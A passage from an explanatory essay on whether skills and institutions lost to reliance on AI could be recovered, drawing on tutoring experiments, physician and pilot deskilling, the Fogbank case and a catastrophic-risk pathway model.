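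Other researchers had already cited the 14 papers more than 3,000 times. A journal retracted one meta-analysis almost a year after publishing it, following a complaint from two Norwegian scholars. AI probably supplied some of the invented references, but older problems also contributed. O'Neill found that two-thirds of journals' calls for papers on the subject specifically asked for research on AI's benefits. The audit shows that outsiders can still find such errors, but also how much damage can accumulate first when the people responsible for checking research don't check it.

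### Whether these losses would be easy to reverse

There are good reasons to expect fast recovery from many of these losses. A doctor whose skill has faded from lack of practice is still at work and can start using it again, whereas the mathematicians who left Göttingen were abroad or dead. Textbooks and recordings also remain. Some losses may not matter. Few people can still navigate by the stars, and this does little harm as long as other methods work. Losing a skill to AI is harmful mainly if the AI fails or makes mistakes that people can no longer catch.

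AI could also help people relearn what they have lost. In one experiment covered by the Stanford review, 770 Taiwanese high-school students took a five-month programming course with an AI tutor. Students for whom an AI-based method also chose suitable practice problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in an exam without AI than students who got the problems in a fixed order. In another experiment, American tutors who received suggestions from AI during lessons taught more effectively, and the least experienced improved most. This matters for recovery because a profession that has lost its best teachers would have to rely on inexperienced ones.

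But the evidence that AI can replace teachers is weaker. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) reports that the benefit of AI-assisted tutoring seems to depend heavily on how involved a human tutor is. In Turkey, an AI tool for secondary-school teachers had no clear effect on test scores overall, but it lowered the scores of students whose teachers were weaker than average. Those teachers had mostly used it to produce teaching materials, which they changed little. Walker and colleagues also find no evidence yet on whether learning gains from AI last in the long term. If a society had already lost most of its good teachers, AI might help it less than these experiments suggest.

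Practical skills are harder to restore than facts, because much of the knowledge behind them is tacit. When American engineers were trying to remake Fogbank, an AI might have helped them guess which impurity was missing, but they would still have had to run the tests. In surgery or air traffic control, mistakes during relearning could kill people, so beginners need supervision from someone who already has the skill.

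How long recovery stays easy therefore depends on how long such people remain. Suppose doctors work for 30 years after training, and hospitals stop teaching them to examine patients without AI. After 10 years, about two-thirds of working doctors would still have learned the old way, though many would be out of practice. After 25 years, only a sixth would have, all of them close to retirement. The US aviation regulator has urged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allow, so that they keep the skill. Hospitals could do the same at little cost if they start while experienced doctors are still there to teach.

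A society that doesn't preserve such skills may discover the loss only in an emergency. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path to catastrophe in which many small disruptions weaken a society until a single event overwhelms it. If AI had been running Ukraine's grid for twenty years before the 2015 attack, few staff might have known how to restore power by hand, and the blackout could have lasted weeks instead of hours.

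Institutions can also be hard to restore when people still have the skills. A tax office that replaced its staff with AI could rehire many of them after five years, but it would need the money and a government that wanted them back. If the AI collected taxes cheaply and most people were content, there would be little pressure to return to the old system, just as there was little pressure to move the lost air hub back to Berlin.
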